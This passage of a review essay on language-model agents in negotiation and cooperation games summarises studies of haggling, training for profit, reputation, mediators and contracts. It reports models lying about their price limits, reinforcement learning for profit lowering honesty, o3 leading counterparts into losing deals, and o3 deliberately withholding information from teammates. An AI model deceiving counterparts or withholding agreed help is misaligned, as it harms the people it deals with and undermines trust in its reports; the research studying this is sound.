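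When only one side knew both limits, the other side got the better price. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got 70 per cent of the gain and the informed sellers got 29 per cent. Uninformed sellers got 68 per cent. All five models showed this pattern, some less strongly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that uninformed agents open with extreme offers and informed agents make concessions towards them.

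An example shows how that could work. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the true limits are $1.65 and $2.55. An uninformed buyer might open at $1.20, since it doesn't know that the seller would refuse. An informed seller has no reason to ask for more than $2.55, because it knows the buyer would refuse. If they then meet halfway, they trade at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75 per cent of the gain. If both know the limits, and the buyer opens at $1.65 and the seller at $2.55, meeting halfway splits the gain equally. The results look much like this, but this explanation of what the models were doing is still a guess.

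According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, this is the opposite of what game theory predicts. But one of the arguments they cite assumes that the informed side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which neither side can do alone in their game. In the two-message bargaining of Erdogan and colleagues, the first player makes such an offer. Giving exact figures only to sellers raised the gains of sellers who went first, for all ten models. When the buyer went first, the same information left the seller's gains unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. Knowing the other side's limit seems to help mainly when a player can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. However, Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that a few preliminary runs with alternating offers gave similar results to their main experiment.

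### Lying about limits

Players who can talk may also lie about their limits. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues print, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller has a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer has a value of 26.6. The buyer offers 25. The seller calculates in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6, but tells the buyer that 25 is below its cost. The buyer concludes that the seller's cost is probably a little above 25 and makes a final offer of 26. The seller again claims that the offer is below its cost and rejects it, giving up a profit of 3.6. The buyer relied on the false claim in its reasoning, but that doesn't prove the claim caused the higher offer, because the buyer had already raised its offer from 23.3 to 25 before the seller made the claim.

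To measure such behaviour, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and rate honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, 2 means keeping quiet, and 4 means being helpful even against one's own interest. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 across the five models, below the 2 that a player would have scored by keeping its limit to itself. On a similar scale for credulity, uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7, where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

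Some of the misleading talk is ordinary haggling. In one example, a seller with a minimum price of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", which is hard to classify as true or false. Other cases are clearer, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that named a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. The scores depend on what GPT-5.2 counts as misleading, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models in the experiment.

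Despite the informed agents' lies, the uninformed agents got the better price, although Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest at one point that credulous agents made concessions against their own interest. The informed agents might have done even worse by telling the truth. Testing this would require a condition in which they have to be honest.

Comparing the five models doesn't show whether dishonesty benefits the player who lies either, because each model played against itself and any gain one copy made by lying was a loss for the other. All five models averaged about half of the available gain per player, and they would have done so however honest they were.

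### Training for profit

Training gives a better test because it can change one player while the other stays the same. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model played each negotiation 16 times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in the more profitable attempts. The reward was the trained player's share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for honesty.

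Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 per cent of the available gain, and training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. Honesty ratings fell by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. With one method, trained sellers got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average.

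The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour rather than towards an equal split, and the agents closed fewer deals. When only one side knew both limits, total gains fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available. Sellers' honesty ratings also dropped.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that training for bargaining profit produces deceptive policies, but their evidence for harder bargaining is stronger than their evidence for more lying. In their printed example from the joint training, the trained and untrained agents send almost the same bland messages, and only the prices differ. GPT-5.2 rated whole transcripts, so it may have marked agents down for making tougher offers. Counting false statements about limits before and after training would show how much of the drop in ratings comes from lies.

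Reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent bargain harder. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 haggled with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored many of the deals but reduced the share again. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a loss. What an agent learns also depends on its opponent, and the untrained buyers in the Qwen3-8B experiment could evidently be pushed into paying too much.

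### Walking away from a bad deal

In the experiments by Erdogan and Miceli-Barone, every haggling pair could gain from a deal. The rice sellers and buyers could have traded at $2.10 every time, since no seller's minimum was above that price and no buyer's maximum was below it. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to such a case, so deal rates of 97.5 per cent or more don't show that language models have overcome the problem it describes.

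Bergemann and colleagues had five models negotiate over products from Craigslist and Amazon, in every combination of buyer and seller, 15,000 times in total. In a third of these negotiations, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so any deal meant a loss for at least one of them. The agents didn't know which negotiations these were. They had up to ten rounds and made binding offers separately from their messages, so it was clear what they had agreed.

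When a good deal existed, the models missed it 2 to 14 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its role. That is far below the 44 per cent in the equilibrium of the one-round game, but these agents could revise their offers, and their limits were drawn from a different distribution.

The most demanding model, OpenAI's o3, also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price faster than they did. It got 77 per cent of the gain on the deals it made and sold in 95.6 per cent of the cases where a deal was possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offers fastest as a buyer, and it got the smallest share (24 per cent) and the fewest deals (86 per cent). Big demands didn't have the same effect as in the sealed-bid auction, because o3 could lower its price when a buyer refused. The prompts also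 recommended ambitious opening offers and gradual concessions, so part of the difference may come from how well each model followed this advice.

When no good deal existed, the agents nearly always walked away, except when o3 was the buyer. It got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5 per cent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent, while o3 itself almost never accepted a loss.

An agent can accept a loss without pressure from the other side. In the haggling game of Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept losing prices in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it lacked exact figures, and the software blocked all 13. In 11 of the 13, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should reject the price but tried to accept it anyway. In one of these, a buyer with a value of 41.4 tried to accept a price of 55.

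### Supply contracts and the cost of delay

An equilibrium can be a benchmark for how fast agents should agree as well as what they should agree on. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used one to judge nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A manufacturer and a retailer negotiate how many units the retailer will buy and the total payment. The retailer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the manufacturer knows only that both are equally likely. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop. Both sides know how much each loses from delay.

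The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player makes the best offer it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs after each move by the other. When the manufacturer goes first, it makes an offer that a retailer with high demand accepts at once. A retailer with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer. The manufacturer infers from the refusal that demand is low and accepts the counteroffer in round 2. When the retailer goes first, the manufacturer can infer demand from the opening offer, and they agree in round 1. On average, agreement therefore takes 1.25 rounds.

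| | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds taken | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains | 95.4% | 100% |
| Same, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models nearly always found a good contract but took more than twice as long as they would have in equilibrium, so they lost about a third of the possible gains after accounting for delay. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test, because the agents exchange messages in seconds and a real company might lose nothing by waiting that long.

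They conclude that a model's capability determines how much value it creates. The companies' strongest models got an average of 98.9 per cent of the gains, and their weakest got 91.0 per cent. But the strongest models took longer, and after the cost of delay both groups got about 65 per cent. The prompt stated this cost, so a stronger player should have taken it into account. Capability made a clearer difference to losses. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

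How the two sides divided the gains depended on the model's developer. When copies of the same model played each other, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The three Qwen models ranged from 53 to 91 per cent, so the developer is only a rough guide to the split. When the strongest models from different developers played each other, Qwen3-Max kept just 27 per cent as a seller, although it was among the most efficient models when playing itself.

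The discount factors in the prompt mattered even more, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in the division that Liang and Xu could attribute to their experimental settings. That fits Rubinstein's model, in which the more patient player gets more. The 90 per cent figure also reflects how widely Liang and Xu varied patience, from a discount factor of 0.4, where a round of delay destroys more than half the value, to 0.9. A company can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt, so the agent can bargain as if it were more patient than the company.

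### People, language models and a statistical agent

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people and with a program written for the game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player has private values for the other colours, from $0.10 to $1.00. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, moving the chip to the second player creates $0.70 of value, which they can share if the second player gives green chips in return. Players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in total, and they can't talk.

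The program, which Qian and colleagues call a Bayesian agent, keeps a probability for every combination of values that the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself, and after each acceptance or refusal it discards the values that the response rules out. People, language models and Bayesian agents each played only with their own kind, starting from the same chips and values.

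| | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well, but they traded differently. People usually proposed to swap similar numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the models readily accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

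The Bayesian agents' lead depends partly on their playing with copies of themselves. They assume that other players will accept any profitable trade, which is true of their copies but not of people, who may refuse an offer they find unfair. A generous language model could also do much worse against a Bayesian agent than against its own copies, but no game mixed different types of player. Both language models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

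### A marketplace with real goods

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long classified marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. NDTV, citing TechCrunch, reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. They told their agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, and the agents negotiated. According to Erdogan and colleagues, the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

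Anthropic tested whether stronger models would bargain better, and Liang and Xu report that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. In Liang and Xu's own experiment, this advantage held between two OpenAI models, but not reliably between models from different developers.

Project Deal shows that agents can haggle over real belongings, but not how many good deals they missed, because nobody knows the employees' true price limits, and the employees themselves may not have known them exactly. The deals averaged about $22, so someone who misjudged what an item was worth to them by $10 could easily lose on a sale, even if both agents bargained well.

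## Reputation, mediators and contracts as remedies

Most remedies so far have changed the agents' rewards, their training or their idea of a good deal. Designers can also leave the agents selfish and change the rules around the game so that each agent does best for itself by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such changes: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Under all four, players keep every option they had in the original game, and no outsider adds money.

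### What each change adds

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and remember what everyone did. In the running example, both players get 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does. If only one contributes, the free-rider gets 7 and the contributor gets 3. With these payoffs, a grim trigger strategy sustains cooperation if the discount factor is at least one third.

Reputation can also deter free-riding when partners change, because players can see what a new partner did to others. Suppose everyone starts in good standing, and a player permanently loses that standing if it keeps its coins when its partner is in good standing. Players contribute with partners in good standing and keep their coins with anyone else. If X free-rides on Y, it gains 1 coin, but every later partner keeps its coins. X therefore loses 2 coins per round, just as it would if it had continued playing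 Y, so the threshold is again one third.

Reputation only works as a remedy if players can refuse to contribute alongside a known free-rider without damaging their own standing. Otherwise nobody would want to refuse. To tell a justified refusal from free-riding, players need to know how their partner, their partner's earlier partners, and the partners of those partners behaved.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everybody knows in advance. Suppose the mediator contributes for both players if both delegate, and keeps that player's coins if only one does. If Y delegates, X gets 6 by delegating too. If X keeps its coins instead, the mediator keeps Y's, and X gets 4. If Y doesn't delegate, the mediator keeps X's coins, so X gets what it would have got by keeping them itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than keeping and sometimes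 better, even in a single round.

A contract changes the payoffs by moving coins between the players. Suppose X and Y agree that if only one of them contributes, the other pays the contributor t coins:

| | Y contributes | Y keeps |
|---|---|---|
| X contributes | 6, 6 | 3 + t, 7 − t |
| X keeps | 7 − t, 3 + t | 4, 4 |

If Y contributes, X prefers to contribute when 6 > 7 − t. If Y keeps its coins, X prefers to contribute when 3 + t > 4. Both conditions simplify to t > 1, because contributing costs X exactly 1 coin before any transfer, whatever Y does. With a transfer of 1.5, contributing is the dominant strategy for both players, so both contribute and neither has to pay the transfer.

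The four changes make different demands:

| | What players must be able to see | What they must rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | the partner's past actions | a good enough chance of another round |
| Reputation | past actions of the partner and of its partners | accurate records, and later partners who act on them |
| Mediation | the mediator's plan | the mediator keeping to its plan |
| Contract | the terms | an enforcer who knows who contributed |

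Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. If every player strictly prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this also requires that further rounds are likely enough. The proofs all work like the grim trigger strategy. Everyone does their part, and if anyone deviates, everyone goes back to the original equilibrium.

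However, the bad equilibrium, in which both players keep their coins, also remains. If Y is going to reject every contract, X loses nothing by rejecting them too. The theorem shows that selfish players can cooperate under these rules, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and paired every model with every other. The four games were:

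- A Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.
- A three-player public goods game with one coin each and f = 1.5.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets 2 points more than it, and the other player gets 2 points less than it. Undercutting the other player by one therefore pays, until both name 2.
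- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over more money, and the other, whose business quadruples whatever it receives, decides whether to share the proceeds. Only the second player gains by defecting against a cooperator.

In a single round without any mechanism, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80 per cent of public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' earlier finding that conventional models contribute and reasoning models free-ride. The two results are hard to compare because the earlier prompts did not specify a goal and the earlier games lasted 15 rounds rather than one.

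In the repetition and reputation games, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and models saw the last three rounds. In the mediation and contract games, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on the proposals. They then played with the winning proposal, but could still decline to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The averages come from the paper, and the scores for individual games are its payoffs converted to this scale.

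| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
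| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the best average largely because of the public goods game, where they recovered 88 per cent of the gain from cooperation, while repetition recovered only a third. In a repeated game, a player cannot punish one free-rider in a group of three without also hurting the other contributor, but a contract can penalise only the free-rider. Contracts were also easy to write for this game, since 94 per cent of the models' proposals would have made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did. Much of the gap between contracts and mediation comes from GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good.

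### Why changing partners hurt

The reputation scores are much lower than those for repetition, although the theory treats the two alike. When partners changed, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history, so a good record did not help a player. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except Gemini free-rode or undercut at least half the time. A few early defectors can undermine cooperation in such a population, because players that refuse to cooperate with them then look like defectors to their own next partners.

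Information about earlier partners lowered the average score from 0.321 to 0.227, although it should have solved this last problem by showing which refusals were justified. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly, and their other tests in the Prisoner's Dilemma support this. In those tests, the models cooperated less as further rounds became more likely. When the models saw only the partner's own record, the score fell from 0.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 0.32 at 0.9. This is the opposite of what any threshold for patience predicts, so the cooperation in these runs did not come from a calculation about the future.

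### What happens when users switch to better models

An average over six models includes weak players that few people would keep using. Tewolde and colleagues therefore used replicator dynamics to simulate what would happen if users moved to the models that earned most. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, its share grows or shrinks according to how much it earns against the current mix.

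Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because the other models exploited GPT-4o, the main cooperator, until it disappeared from the population. With a mechanism, the score rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracts. Under these mechanisms, models that defect provoke retaliation or lose the mediator's help, so they earn less and their share shrinks. The remaining models then meet fewer defectors, which makes cooperation even more profitable. The method can't handle the reputation games.

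That result matters because selection pressure usually undermines cooperation in social dilemmas. But the simulation only changes how common six fixed models are. None of the models learns, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model for profit under these rules. Such a model might learn to write contracts with terms that its partners misread.

### Telling agents how alike they are

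Another proposal is to tell agents how similar they are, without changing the payoffs or actions. If two agents always make the same choice, one can't defect while the other cooperates, so both do better by cooperating. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold for cooperation from this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Suppose the partner makes the same choice as X with probability b and otherwise defects. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as CoopEval's, X expects 2b points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if b is above one half. In the running public goods example, the same reasoning gives 3 + 3b points for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so the threshold is one third.

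Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because X's choice is evidence about Y's, but not under causal decision theory, because X's choice doesn't affect Y's and defecting earns 1 point more whatever Y does. A contract, unlike similarity, makes cooperation the better choice under either theory.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent. Six never cooperated at 0 and always cooperated at 100, and most of these switched between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 (70 per cent of the time) and never at 100. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent, three of the four responsive models they retested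 switched at much lower scores, which suggests that they were doing something like the calculation above.

In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates. The researchers point out that at 50 per cent similarity, both partners match a player's choice only a quarter of the time. That can't justify the other models' drop in cooperation. Each partner's contribution adds the same half coin whether or not the other contributes, so the similarity threshold for cooperating stays at one half, as in the researchers' own theory.

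More worryingly, some models cooperated even when the similarity score was meaningless. The researchers told them that the score came from one of ten tests, including two that compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to scores from these two tests as well. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Anyone who can make up a similarity score can therefore get some models to cooperate with an agent that will defect.

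Similarity scores based on models' actual answers gave mixed results. Kundu and colleagues measured how often five models gave the same answers to moral questions and told the models the result. The models then recovered 73 per cent of the gain from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They recovered 2 per cent when the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers differed widely. But when the models read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged the similarity themselves, they recovered 62 per cent.

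The researchers rank the better versions just above mediation in CoopEval. This ranking is misleading because it compares a score from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with averages over four games. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition reached 0.77 and mediation 0.83, so a score of 0.73 would rank below both.

### Paying a team of models to contribute

The other mechanisms redistribute what the players already have, but a developer who trains a team can simply add rewards. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, did this with three small language models that work on a problem one after another. Each sees the previous model's output, or all earlier outputs, and writes its own. A model's contribution is the quality of its output, c_i, and its cost depends on the text it processes. The group's score C is the quality of the last output. Model i then receives

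(ρ/n) · C − cost − P (only if C is below a target B) + γ · (c_i/B) · C

The first term is a share of the public good, like f/n in the ordinary game. P is a penalty applied to every model if the group misses its target. The last term is a bonus that grows with both the model's own quality and the group's, so a model that leaves the work to others gets a smaller bonus.

Liang and colleagues prove that with large enough values of ρ, γ and P, the game has a unique equilibrium in which every model contributes and the group reaches its target. Much of this result follows from the assumptions. A model's quality can't fall to zero, so "everyone contributes" is partly true by definition. The proof also requires ρ/n to be greater than the cost of one more unit of quality. For the last model, whose quality is the group's score, this is like setting f above n in the ordinary game, which removes the temptation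 to free-ride. The bonus matters more for the earlier models, whose effect on the final score is indirect.

In tests, the scheme raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 79 to 93 per cent when models saw only the previous output, and from 77 to 96 per cent when they saw everything. The best of the three models scored 92 per cent alone when given a few worked examples, so the chain did worse than its best member before training and slightly better afterwards. The tests compared the full scheme only with no scheme, so they don't show whether the public goods reward worked better than training on the final score alone would have. The accuracy scores also don't show whether any model was free-riding before training.

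### Unequal players

None of the three studies changed players' endowments or returns one at a time, as Hauser and colleagues did with people. CoopEval comes closest with the trust game, its only game with different roles. Repetition came first in that game at 0.89, followed by mediation at 0.81 and contracts at 0.78, the reverse of the usual order. Contracts were harder to write for the trust game. Only half to two thirds of most models' proposals made cooperation stable, though 83 per cent of Claude's did. Liang and colleagues' models differ in ability, and the weakest did most harm when it went last in the chain. Accuracy in maths was then between 61 and 72 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent otherwise.

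For the public goods game, the effect of inequality has to be calculated. In the earlier example, X starts with 6 coins, Y with 2, and f is 1.5, so full contribution leaves each player with 6. A contract that transfers more than 1.5 coins from a lone free-rider makes contributing dominant for both players, but X has no reason to sign because it gets 6 either way. (The theorem doesn't apply here, since it requires an outcome that everyone strictly prefers.) Y would have to pay X an additional amount, s, for signing. X then gets 6 + s and Y gets 6 − s, so any s between 0 and 4 leaves both better off than they would be with no contract.

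The players must now bargain over s. Splitting the gain equally means s = 2 and final payoffs of 8 and 4, while equal payoffs would require s = 0. If X can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can ask for almost 4. A contract that would end free-riding can therefore still fail because the players disagree about s or hide what the deal is worth to them.

CoopEval provides some evidence that a contract's terms matter even when the players are in equal positions. In its public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 coins, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 coin it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's results varied so much between repeats that a few bad contracts may explain most of the loss.

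A mediator can't pay X, because it only chooses actions. It could still carry out the partial agreement described earlier, in which each player contributes 2 coins, but the pair would then gain only 2 coins instead of the 4 it would gain from full contribution. Similarity between the players is no better as a remedy. With endowments of 5 and 3, X gains from contributing only if similarity is at least 56 per cent, while Y needs only 20 per cent. With endowments of 6 and 2, X gains nothing by contributing, even if it is certain that Y will make the same choice.

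When players start with unequal endowments, a reputation system could record either the number of coins each player contributes or the proportion of their endowment. If X has 6 coins, Y has 2, and each contributes 2, a record of coins would treat them alike even though Y gave everything and X gave a third. A record that rewarded large contributions would favour players who started with more. A record of proportions would reflect how willing players were to contribute rather than how much they had, but later partners could check it only if they knew everyone's endowment. This problem didn't arise in CoopEval because each player in its public goods game had one coin.

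### Noisy payoffs

None of the three studies tested noisy payoffs either. In CoopEval, payoffs were exact and past actions were visible. But models chose probabilities instead of actions, and later players saw only the action that the software drew. The record could therefore show a defection by a model that had chosen to cooperate 90 per cent of the time.

If players saw only their payoffs, a bad result would no longer prove that anyone had defected. In a repeated game, a mistaken punishment harms only the pair involved, at least at first, but with reputation, one unlucky round could count against a player with every later partner. Orzan and colleagues' agents cooperated more with reputations when their readings of f were noisy, but the software assigned those reputations using the true f and the true actions.

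A contract has the same weakness if the enforcer makes mistakes. Suppose it misjudges each player's action with probability ε, independently. Contributing instead of keeping then improves X's expected transfer by t(1 − 2ε), so the transfer must satisfy

t > 1/(1 − 2ε)

If the enforcer misjudges each player 10 per cent of the time, a transfer of more than 1.25 is enough to maintain the incentive to contribute. At 25 per cent, the transfer must be more than 2. However, with a 10 per cent error rate, one of two honest contributors wrongly pays the other in 18 per cent of rounds. These payments cancel out over time only if the enforcer misjudges both players equally often.

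Uncertainty about f is harder to fix with a bigger transfer. In the game with 4 coins each, contributing costs 4 − 2f, so a transfer of 1.5 stops working if f turns out to be below 1.25. A transfer of 3.5 would still work at lower values of f, but it would also make both players contribute at f = 0.5, where each ends up with 2 coins instead of 4. A contract whose terms depend on f would be better, if the players could agree afterwards on what f had been.

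Mediation should handle bad luck best, because the mediator responds only to who has delegated, so a low payoff triggers no punishment. Like a contract, however, it fixes a plan to contribute, which does harm whenever f is below 1. The weak point of Liang and colleagues' scheme is the group penalty. If the grader scores good work below the target, every model incurs the penalty P even though none has shirked, and a small error is enough when the work is near the target.

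## What a score in these games can and cannot show

CoopEval scores a remedy by how much of the gain from cooperation the players recover. Other studies count contributions, deals or equal splits, and the choice of measure can change which agent looks more cooperative. Even a well-chosen measure only describes behaviour in one game, under one prompt and with particular partners, so calling an agent cooperative in general requires further evidence.

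### Four measures that can disagree

In a public goods game, the contribution rate is the share of coins that players put in the pot, and the total payoff is the amount the group ends up with. In bargaining, the agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and equality of division compares the two sides' gains.

Suppose three pairs play the running example with 4 coins each, half the time at f = 0.5 and half the time at f = 1.5:

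| Both players | Contribution rate | Total at f = 0.5 | Total at f = 1.5 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always contribute | 100% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| contribute only if f is above 1 | 50% | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| never contribute | 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The pair that always contributes has twice the contribution rate of the selective pair but a lower total payoff. It earns no more than the pair that never contributes. An equality score can't distinguish the three pairs, because each splits its total payoff evenly.

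The contribution rate is misleading here because contributing harms the group at f = 0.5 and helps it at f = 1.5. At f = 3.5, even a purely selfish player would contribute. An average over several values of f therefore combines contributions made through error, generosity and self-interest.

Payoffs have a different weakness, because a player's payoff also depends on its partner's choices. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* uses each player's final assets as its measure of cooperation in a public goods game with f = 1.3. If one player contributes 100 dollars in a round and the other keeps 100, the contributor has 65 and the free-rider has 165, so the free-rider gets the higher cooperation score. Adding both players' assets avoids this problem, since the total rises with every dollar contributed.

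In bargaining, a buyer that accepts every price has a perfect agreement rate, even if it loses money. The Bayesian agents that Qian and colleagues tested earned the most even though they had many offers refused. When bargaining breaks down, the payoffs are perfectly equal because both sides get nothing.

In practice too, two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information, and each copy needed four pieces to finish a task. A copy lost nothing by sending a piece, and every copy was prompted to maximise the group's revenue. GPT-4.1-mini's response rate (truthful replies as a share of requests) was 77 per cent, but it finished 5.8 per cent as many tasks as perfect play would have. DeepSeek-R1 had a response rate of 52 per cent and finished 45.8 per cent as many.

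### What else can move a score

A model's score can depend on how the game is worded. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reran familiar games on twelve open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, changing one detail of the set-up at a time. Behaviour shifted significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons where the same information was only presented differently, and in 56 of 111 where the content or settings changed, such as through a new persona or a moral framing. A few format changes had large effects. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points.

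The units of the payoffs may also matter. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change a selfish player's incentives, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a change of scale may affect how models play, and that the effect may differ by language.

**The goal in the prompt.** In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round under a neutral persona and in none under a self-interested one. When a prompt tells a model to maximise its own points, as CoopEval's did, defection is partly a sign that the model follows instructions. Defection under such instructions is still worth measuring, because companies may well give them to their agents, but it doesn't show what the model would do without them. Studies that set different goals also don't measure the same thing.

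What a model is told about its partner can also raise or lower its contributions, depending on the goal it is given. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of different models played 20 rounds of a public goods game with 10 points each and f = 1.6. Some prompts falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. This raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both players were instructed to be selfish, and lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both were instructed to put collective welfare first.

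Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons. The effect on selfish pairs shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points. Because they made all three changes at once, it is unclear which one reduced the effect, but an effect that shrinks this much when the prompts change can't be a stable trait of the models.

A player can look generous because it hasn't understood the payoffs. In a variant of the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting an offer. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points.

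Yadav and colleagues tried to determine whether models were unwilling or unable to cooperate by automating half of the exchange. When software answered every request, OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9 per cent of perfect play, so it could evidently ask for what it needed and submit its work. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, the group reached only 15.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that o3 was withholding information, and they report deliberate refusals in many models' written reasoning.

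The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. When it did everything itself, it had a response rate of 94.6 per cent and reached 50.4 per cent of perfect play. With automatic requests, its score fell to 17.2 per cent of perfect play. A model whose only problem is unwillingness to share shouldn't do worse when its partners ask for more. The software sent requests for every missing piece to every agent that held it, so o3-mini may have failed to keep up with the volume. Repeating the test with the same number of requests as in the original game would help show whether it did.

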